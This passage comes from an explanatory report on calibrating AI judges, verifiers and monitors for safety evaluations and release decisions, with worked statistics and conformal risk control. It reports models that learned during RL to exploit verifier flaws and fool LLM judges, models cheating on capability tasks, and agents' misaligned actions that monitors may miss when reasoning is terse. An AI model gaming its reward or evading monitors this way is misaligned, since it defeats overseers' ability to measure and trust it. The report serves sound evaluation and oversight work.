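Five verifiers are too few to show what level of accuracy between those two figures is safe. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to math-verify, because the tool's weakness on text and multiple-choice answers matters little when the training questions are mathematical. An LLM judge with the same overall accuracy might reward many more wrong answers.

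The algorithm in this experiment, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), can give a single wrong acceptance a large effect. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, and GRPO compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training makes a response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the verifier accepts eight of the 16 responses, each accepted response gets an $A_i$ of 1. On questions that the model can't yet solve, the verifier's mistakes are the only source of reward. If all 16 responses are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that response gets an $A_i$ of almost 4.

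A verifier's measured error rates can stop holding even if the verifier never changes. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of the wrong responses that contain a certain feature and 5% of the other wrong responses. If 2% of a model's wrong responses contain the feature, the verifier's specificity is about 93%. Training then rewards the feature until 60% of the wrong responses contain it, and specificity falls to 44%. If the model's true accuracy is now 50% and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers, correcting the score with the old error rates gives an estimated accuracy of 78%.

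Here, training steers the model towards answers the verifier misjudges, so the difference between the calibration data and the new data isn't accidental, as it can be elsewhere. This would happen even if, before training, the team had calibrated the verifier on fresh labels from people with no stake in the result.

Gupta and Joshi describe several experiments in which this happened. With one LLM judge, 94% of the model's outputs ended up as only a stock opening phrase. In a controlled arithmetic test, researchers built a verifier that rewarded responses containing a certain word, and the model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when it trained with an error-free verifier. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports a similar problem when its verifier was used in training. The agent learned to produce text that confused the LLM judge inside the verifier, and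 the developers had to add another check.

Models don't always learn to exploit a flaw. In the arithmetic test, the model did not learn to exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. In another study, programming tests that accepted some wrong programs raised the training score, but such programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Whether exploitation grows depends on whether the model produces the feature that triggers the flaw often enough for training to reinforce it.

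It is uncertain how much specificity typically falls, because most researchers measure verifiers on a fixed set of responses. Gupta and Joshi call the decline a hypothesis for verifiers that use a reference answer. Their main evidence comes from a verifier that doesn't use a reference answer. Its specificity fell from 68% to 17% as the responses came from stronger models, but no model in that test was trained against the verifier.

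Evaluating the trained model with a different verifier helps only if the new one doesn't share the old one's weaknesses. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained against one set of judges learned to fool the separate judge that researchers used as the standard. The model won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test. People therefore need to label some of the model's responses after training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting the verifier's error rates on the model's responses at the start and end of training.

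### People with a stake in the result

An honest labeller who wants a model to pass can still affect the result, because written criteria don't settle every case. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its responses break a policy. Out of 1,000 responses, eight are clear violations and ten are borderline. The violation rate is 0.8% if the labeller excuses every borderline response and 1.8% if they excuse none. An independent judge can't prevent this, because the judge's accuracy is measured against the labels.

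Even when the labels are fixed, the people who report results can choose which judge, prompt or group of questions to emphasise. In Ye and colleagues' study of compressed financial models, two judges of similar accuracy gave clearly different scores, so a reporter with a preferred conclusion could have defended choosing either judge.

Some safeguards reduce this freedom without removing the people involved. Awuni and colleagues hid from their annotators which model had written each answer. They also excluded one of their three annotators and a fifth model family, Falcon, under rules they had set before calculating the preference scores. Without those rules, a reader couldn't rule out that they had made the exclusions to get a clearer result.

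The evidence for this condition is weaker than for the other three. These studies measure judges' errors, not how much a financial or professional interest shifts human labels. A direct test would compare the labels that people inside and outside the developer give to the same borderline responses without knowing which model wrote them.

### When a calibration expires

A calibration applies to a particular judge, prompt, evaluated model and mix of tasks. A change in any of them can make the old error rates wrong:

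- Judge version: Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, warns that providers sometimes update models without clearly changing the version. A team may have a new judge without knowing it.
- Prompt: when Zhu and colleagues altered the prompts of four judges, about a third of the individual verdicts changed.
- Evaluated model: Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen, described earlier, shows how much one judge's error rates can differ between two models.
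- Task mix: the rule-based verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness* rejected far more correct answers once the questions went beyond mathematics.

Even a sensible prompt change can make a model's answers worse. When Commey added generic rules to the prompt of a small Qwen model that answered questions from supplied documents, the number of answers that met the content and citation requirements fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. That prompt was for writing answers, not judging them, but a team has no reason to assume that judge prompts are safer.

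A team can detect changes in a judge by using a fixed set of human-labelled responses. The team saves the judge's original verdicts, reruns the judge after every update, and counts the verdicts that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Language models can give different outputs on identical inputs, so the team should first run the unchanged judge twice to see how many verdicts change without an update.

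The team has to count acceptable and unacceptable responses separately, because overall accuracy can stay the same while a judge becomes much stricter or more lenient.

Commey suggests 50 to 200 examples for a set that a team runs after every change. A set near the lower end of that range can detect only large changes. If a judge newly accepts five of 50 unacceptable responses and newly rejects none, its measured specificity falls by ten points, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time. If it newly accepts ten of 100 and newly rejects none, that probability drops to 0.2%.

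A fixed set of labeled responses can't show whether the judge handles a new model or new tasks well, because the responses come from the old models and tasks. Testing that requires people to label a fresh random sample. The fixed set also loses its value if the team keeps rewriting the judge's prompt to improve the result on it, because the set then becomes tuning data. One way to limit this is to have a colleague run the test and report only whether the judge passed.

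### The case against strict separation

The people who developed a system often understand the task best, including which unusual responses are harmless and which small mistakes cause serious trouble. An outsider who follows the written criteria literally may get these cases wrong. In the study of voice agents by Singh and colleagues, for example, the definitions included no rule for scoring a conversation with no irreversible action, and someone who had built the agent could have supplied one.

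This is a good reason to have developers write the criteria and train the labellers. It may also justify letting developers label responses themselves, provided they don't know which model wrote each response and outsiders label some of the same responses. The other three conditions still apply, because knowing the task well doesn't make it safe to reuse tuning labels, to rely on a judge with the same misconceptions as the model, or to evaluate the model with its own training reward.

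Outside experts are also scarce, and separate labels take more of their time. If a team has labels for 100 unacceptable responses and reserves half of them for tuning, the 95% interval for a specificity of 80% widens from about ±8 to ±11 points. Rotating the labels can reduce this loss of precision. The team tunes the judge on four fifths of the labels, tests it on the rest, and repeats this until every label has been used for testing. Kohli used this method to set the weights of the judges in a panel. It works when software does the tuning, but a person who rewrites prompts by hand will remember the labels from earlier rounds.

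A shortage of expert labels is a reason to compromise on separate labels and outside labellers, but a poor reason to use a related judge or the training verifier. Once experts have labelled a set of responses, testing another judge on them takes only computing time. However, when many judges are tested this way, the one with the best score may have got it partly by luck.

A third objection is that shared judges make results comparable. If every developer used a different judge, a gap between two models might come from the judges. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on a panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally. A fixed public judge removes this variation.

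However, a shared judge makes scores comparable only if it treats every model alike, and a judge from the same family as one developer's models may favour those models. Developers also have a reason to train their models to score well with a judge that everyone uses. The objection therefore conflicts with requiring separate errors and separate training, but not with requiring fresh labels or disinterested labellers, since a team can use both with a shared judge. A developer could publish the shared judge's raw score for comparison with other models, next to a score corrected with human labels on its own model's responses.

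## Why a release decision needs an independently calibrated verifier

Before releasing a model, a developer may compare a rate that a judge has measured, such as the share of unsafe responses, with a limit. Four claims support having independent people calibrate the judge first:

1. A release decision compares a measured rate with a limit.
2. The judge's errors move the measured rate, sometimes across the limit.
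3. Those errors vary with the subject, the form of the answer and the evaluated model, so a published accuracy figure doesn't show how far the rate has moved.
4. A team that tuned the judge tends to underestimate its errors.

If all four are true, the team can't tell from the raw rate whether the model is within the limit, and the team's own correction may not solve the problem.

### Two models near a 1% limit

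Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 1% of its responses break a safety policy. A judge checks 10,000 responses from each of two models, and its error rates differ between the two models, as they can in practice.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True violations | 150 (1.5%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| Share of violations the judge catches | 60% | 90% |
| Share of safe responses it wrongly flags | 0% | 2% |
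| Violations flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Safe responses flagged | 0 | 199 |
| Measured violation rate | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Decision | Release | Withhold |

Both decisions are wrong. Model A passes because the judge misses 60 violations. Model B fails because about four in five of the flags against it are false alarms.

Plain accuracy does not reveal the judge's mistake. The judge is right on 99.4% of model A's responses and 98.0% of model B's, so it is more accurate on model A, which it wrongly lets through.

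According to the formula from Lee and colleagues, the judge's false alarms and missed violations on model B would cancel out at a true violation rate of about 17%. With those error rates, any model with a lower true violation rate looks worse than it is. A judge that misses some violations but raises no false alarms makes every model with violations look better than it is.

### How many labels rare failures demand

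Correcting the measured rate for the judge's errors would give the right answer for both models, but only if the developer knows the judge's error rates precisely. Suppose experts label 1,000 safe responses from model B and find that the judge wrongly flagged 20. The false-alarm rate is then 2%, with a 95% interval of about ±0.9 points. Across that interval, the corrected violation rate ranges from 0% to 1.5%. The limit is in the middle of that range, so 1,000 labels aren't enough to make the decision. Showing that model B is under the limit this way would take about 3,900 labelled safe responses, even if everything else were known exactly.

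For model A, the main uncertainty is how many violations the judge misses. Measuring a catch rate of 60% to within ten points takes about 92 violations, and experts would have to read about 6,100 random responses to find that many. Those labels would put the violation rate at 1.5% ± 0.3 points, which is enough to decide to withhold the model without the judge.

Experts can save time by reading every flagged response and only a random sample of the others. For model B, they read the 244 flagged responses and find 45 violations. A 1% limit corresponds to 100 violations in 10,000 responses, so they need to rule out 55 or more among the unflagged ones. They can rule this out with 95% confidence if they read about 530 unflagged responses and find no violations. In fact, only five unflagged responses are violations, so the chance of finding none is about three in four. If they do find one, they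 have to read more.

The same procedure reveals model A's violations. All 90 flags are real violations, and a sample of 530 unflagged responses has a 96% chance of containing at least one violation that the judge missed. Clearing the model would require a sample of nearly 3,000 unflagged responses with no violations.

### Is it enough to rank the models?

A developer could argue that it doesn't need the true rate, because the new model only has to be safer than the one already in use. Much of the evidence in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of the model's safety tests, compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

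In one test, OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had both models, Astra and Sol, produce that step, and used a language model to simulate their tools' responses. An automated monitor then rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. A rating of 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor rated 34 of Astra's responses 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's, a gap too large to be chance.

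However, a ranking is reliable only if the monitor works about equally well on both models. OpenAI judged misalignment from the models' written reasoning, and in other tests it found that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and leaves out evidence that a monitor needs. If the monitor caught Astra's severe actions only 47% as often as Sol's, that alone would explain the whole gap. There is some evidence against so large a difference, because OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even without the reasoning, and that Astra was easier than Sol to monitor from its actions alone. Astra probably behaved better, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

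The comparison also doesn't show whether 34 is close to the true number of severe actions. Even if people read 3,000 of Astra's unflagged responses and found nothing severe, the monitor could have missed about 54 severe actions, more than it flagged.

No response from either model received a severity of 4. OpenAI says the monitor has only ever given this rating by mistake or in synthetic tests. These tests are useful when real cases are this rare, but real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than planted examples.

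The objection is right that some release decisions don't depend on a rate. OpenAI treats a model as having "Critical" cybersecurity capability if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a high-level goal.

Here experts can check each success themselves. In one test, Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, but OpenAI's experts found that the version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public release, which took another 12 hours. An automated check for a working exploit could have counted the first attempt as a full success.

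### Are frontier judges good enough?

A new frontier model will probably judge better than the older or smaller models behind many published error rates, but whether it is accurate enough depends on the release limit for unsafe responses. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses is excellent for a benchmark on which models score between 40% and 90%. If the limit is 1%, however, those false alarms alone can make a model fail even when all its responses are safe.

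The Astra system card also shows that frontier evaluations still have problems with their graders. In SEC-bench Pro, a model must find known security flaws in the software that runs JavaScript. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably tell whether a submission had triggered the intended flaw, which capped scores. OpenAI added an AI agent that audits the model's work and checks whether repairing the relevant source files stops the attack.

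In another test, a monitor had to detect whether Astra took an action that required the user's confirmation. People at OpenAI read the monitor's misses and found that most were "monitor-grader mismatches" rather than hidden reasoning. For example, the monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation needed confirmation. The published figures for monitors use the grader's labels as ground truth, so a grader error can look like a monitor error.

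OpenAI is retiring a third test partly because it relies on another model to judge success. In the test, a model designs DNA sequences to bind to certain proteins, and specialised models predict how well the designs would work. As scores rise, it would become hard to tell whether a model has become better at biology or has learned to copy the predictors' mistakes.

For some biology tests, OpenAI had human experts answer the same questions and used their scores to set a threshold. This compares the model with people, but it doesn't validate the grader. ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 short-answer questions about faulty laboratory procedures. Nineteen scientists with PhDs took the test, and the threshold is their 80th-percentile score, 54%. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if its refusals count as successes. If the grader rejected 18% of Astra's right answers and accepted no wrong ones, Astra's true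 score with refusals counted as successes would be above 54%. But if the same grader also marked the experts too strictly, the threshold should be higher too.

The chapters on model safety, alignment and capabilities give no figure for how often OpenAI's automated graders agree with human labels. Such a figure would be especially useful for the open-ended tests, where the grader has to decide whether differently worded answers are equivalent.

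Even an accurate grader needs a rule for unusual cases such as refusals, and that rule can decide whether a model's score is above or below a threshold. On a multiple-choice test of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63.3% when refusals counted as failures and 90% when they counted as successes, on either side of the 80% threshold. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound, since a model that refuses may still know the answer.

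Cheating raises a similar problem. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Its result for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. In one of its own tests, OpenAI uses an LLM judge to detect cheating and gives flagged attempts a score of zero, so the judge's errors also affect the capability estimate.

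### Why use human labels if people also make mistakes?

Human labeling mistakes matter a great deal when violations are rare. Wrongly labeling 1% of safe responses as violations could by itself put a safe model at the release limit. But other people can check a doubtful label by reading the response independently, and they can record any disagreement. Replacing human labels with another model's verdicts doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to measure how often that model is wrong.

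Independent labels also avoid the bias that arises when a judge is tuned on the same labels used to measure its accuracy. This bias can be large when violations are rare. If 20 prompts each catch 60% of violations, the prompt that scores best on a set with only 20 violations can appear to catch about 80%. Correcting model A's measured violation rate of 0.9% with that figure gives 1.1%, when the true rate is 1.5%. Independent annotators' mistakes also distort the result, but nobody has selected those mistakes for making the judge look good.

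OpenAI took precautions to reduce the risk that Astra had learned the tests. It wrote several of the alignment tests after Astra had finished training, and half of the prompts in a set of jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had not supplied training data. A separate set of human labels would similarly reduce the risk that a team had fitted the judge to its own calibration data.

### Would a stricter limit be enough?

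Leaving a margin for error doesn't replace measuring the judge's errors, because without knowing them the developer can't tell how large the margin should be. With a 1% limit, for example, the developer could release a model only if the judge measures less than 0.5%. This would stop model A, but only because the judge catches more than a third of its violations. A judge that caught 30% would report 0.45%, and model A would pass again. A stricter limit also wouldn't help model B, which is safe but fails because of false alarms.

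Conformal risk control is a way to choose a cut-off from labelled examples so that the average rate of a particular mistake stays below a target. It usually decides which individual outputs to let through, not whether to release a whole model. Faria, Moin and colleagues (2026), in *LabourCrew*, use it in a system that answers questions about Bangladesh's labour law:

1. The system answers a set of questions and gives each claim in its answers a trust score. The score depends on whether the cited passages exist, whether the quotations match them, how the system found them, and how confident the model says it is.
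2. A reviewer with legal knowledge labels each claim as faithful or unfaithful to the law.
3. For each possible cut-off $\tau$, the team calculates the false-accept rate $\hat R(\tau)$, which counts unfaithful claims that score high enough to pass.
4. The team uses the lowest cut-off that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\tau)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled claims and $\alpha$ the target. If no cut-off does, the system rejects every claim.

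The second term adds one assumed mistake for the next, unlabelled claim. With 99 labelled claims and a target of 10%, the gate can therefore make at most nine false accepts, since (9 + 1)/100 is 10%. This guarantees an expected false-accept rate of at most 10% on new claims, provided the old and new claims are exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would not change their statistical properties.

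In the standard version, the rate is a share of all outputs, including those the gate withholds. If 10% of all outputs are false accepts and the gate releases half of all outputs, one in five released outputs is wrong. A developer that wants to limit the error rate among released outputs needs a different guarantee.

Faria and colleagues report a false-accept rate of 8.1% for this gate, against a target of 10%, and 14.7% when a language model decided directly which claims to accept. The comparison is encouraging, but the evidence is limited. They took the calibration questions from the same 500 they used for evaluation and report many results on all 500, so the calibration and evaluation questions may overlap. The same value, 0.081, also appears in another table as the system's score on a different measure, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. They acknowledge that they assumed,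 without verifying, that the calibration set was representative.

### Limits of a conformal gate

A 1% target requires at least 99 labelled outputs with no false accepts. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average across calibration sets. With one particular set of 99, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

A stronger guarantee limits the chance that the chosen cut-off misses the target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compares several ways to provide this guarantee for the outputs a gate releases. The number of labels needed depends heavily on the method. To show with 90% confidence that no more than 1% of released outputs are wrong, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 15,000 labelled outputs, none of them wrong. The empirical Bernstein bound, which takes the variation in the data into account, requires about 700, and an exact calculation for simple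 yes/no outcomes requires about 230.

Kotte also gives the minimum share of outputs that any gate has to withhold. If the model's error rate is $\mu$ and the target $\alpha$ is lower, that share is

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

Model A has a violation rate of 1.5%, and the limit is 1%. To meet the limit, a perfect judge would have to withhold 51 of the 10,000 responses, or about 0.5%.

The imperfect judge works better as a filter than as a measuring tool. It withholds 90 of model A's violations and leaves 60 among the other 9,910 responses, or 0.6%. Model A does not meet the limit alone, but it could if the developer always ran it with this filter. A decision to release it on that basis would apply to the model and filter together, and would hold only while the filter caught at least about a third of violations. Users who try to evade the filter could push its catch rate below that.

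These gates become unreliable when the data change. Kotte moved cut-offs from one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's error rate was above the target, and the gate missed the target in 14. A method that adjusts the cut-off as results come in also missed it in 14, however quickly it adjusted. A more conservative monitor, which received the correct label for every output, certified none of the 16. The developer therefore has to keep collecting labels after release and may find that no cut-off is safe enough.

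An overall target can also hide a group with many failures. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) proposes separate cut-offs and targets for different kinds of information that an AI agent sends to a tool, and combines kinds with too few examples into one high-risk group. Each group with a 1% target still needs at least 99 labelled examples, so separate guarantees quickly require many labels.

Some systems pass difficult questions from a cheap model to a stronger one. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that checking each stage separately does not show how to control the risk of the whole system. If each of three stages accepts wrong answers on 1% of all questions, the total could be 3%.

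### What a calibration report for a release should contain

Commey recommends that every evaluation include a human-reviewed calibration sample and record the versions of the model and prompts. For early-stage systems, he suggests at least 100 examples, with more for higher-risk ones. A test with 100 random examples and no failures still allows a failure rate of about 3%, so a release with a 1% limit needs considerably more. A calibration report for such a release should contain:

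- The limit and the definition of a violation, both fixed before anyone saw the results, with rules for refusals, cheating and borderline responses.
- The exact judge, including its model version, prompt, output limit and the parts of the response it received. The report should also state how the team counted missing verdicts, and whether the evaluated model had trained against this judge or a related one.
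- How the team chose the responses for labelling, who labelled them and whom those people work for. Readers also need to know whether the labellers saw the judge's verdicts, how often they disagreed, and which labels the team had used to tune the judge.
- All four counts of right and wrong verdicts for the evaluated model, separately for each important subject and form of answer. With the counts and the sampling method, an outsider can recalculate every error rate.
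- The raw and corrected violation rates with their confidence intervals, and the result under any other reasonable scoring rule that would change the decision.
- The number of unflagged responses that people read and the number of violations they found.
- For a conformal gate, the target, the number of labelled examples, the share of outputs withheld and the evidence that the calibration data resemble real use.
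- The changes that would require a new calibration, such as an update to the judge or a new group of users.

The judge flagged 244 of model B's 10,000 responses, and experts confirmed 45 of these as violations. The experts also read 530 randomly chosen unflagged responses and found no violations. The violation rate in the test set is therefore at least 0.45% and, with 95% confidence, below 1%.
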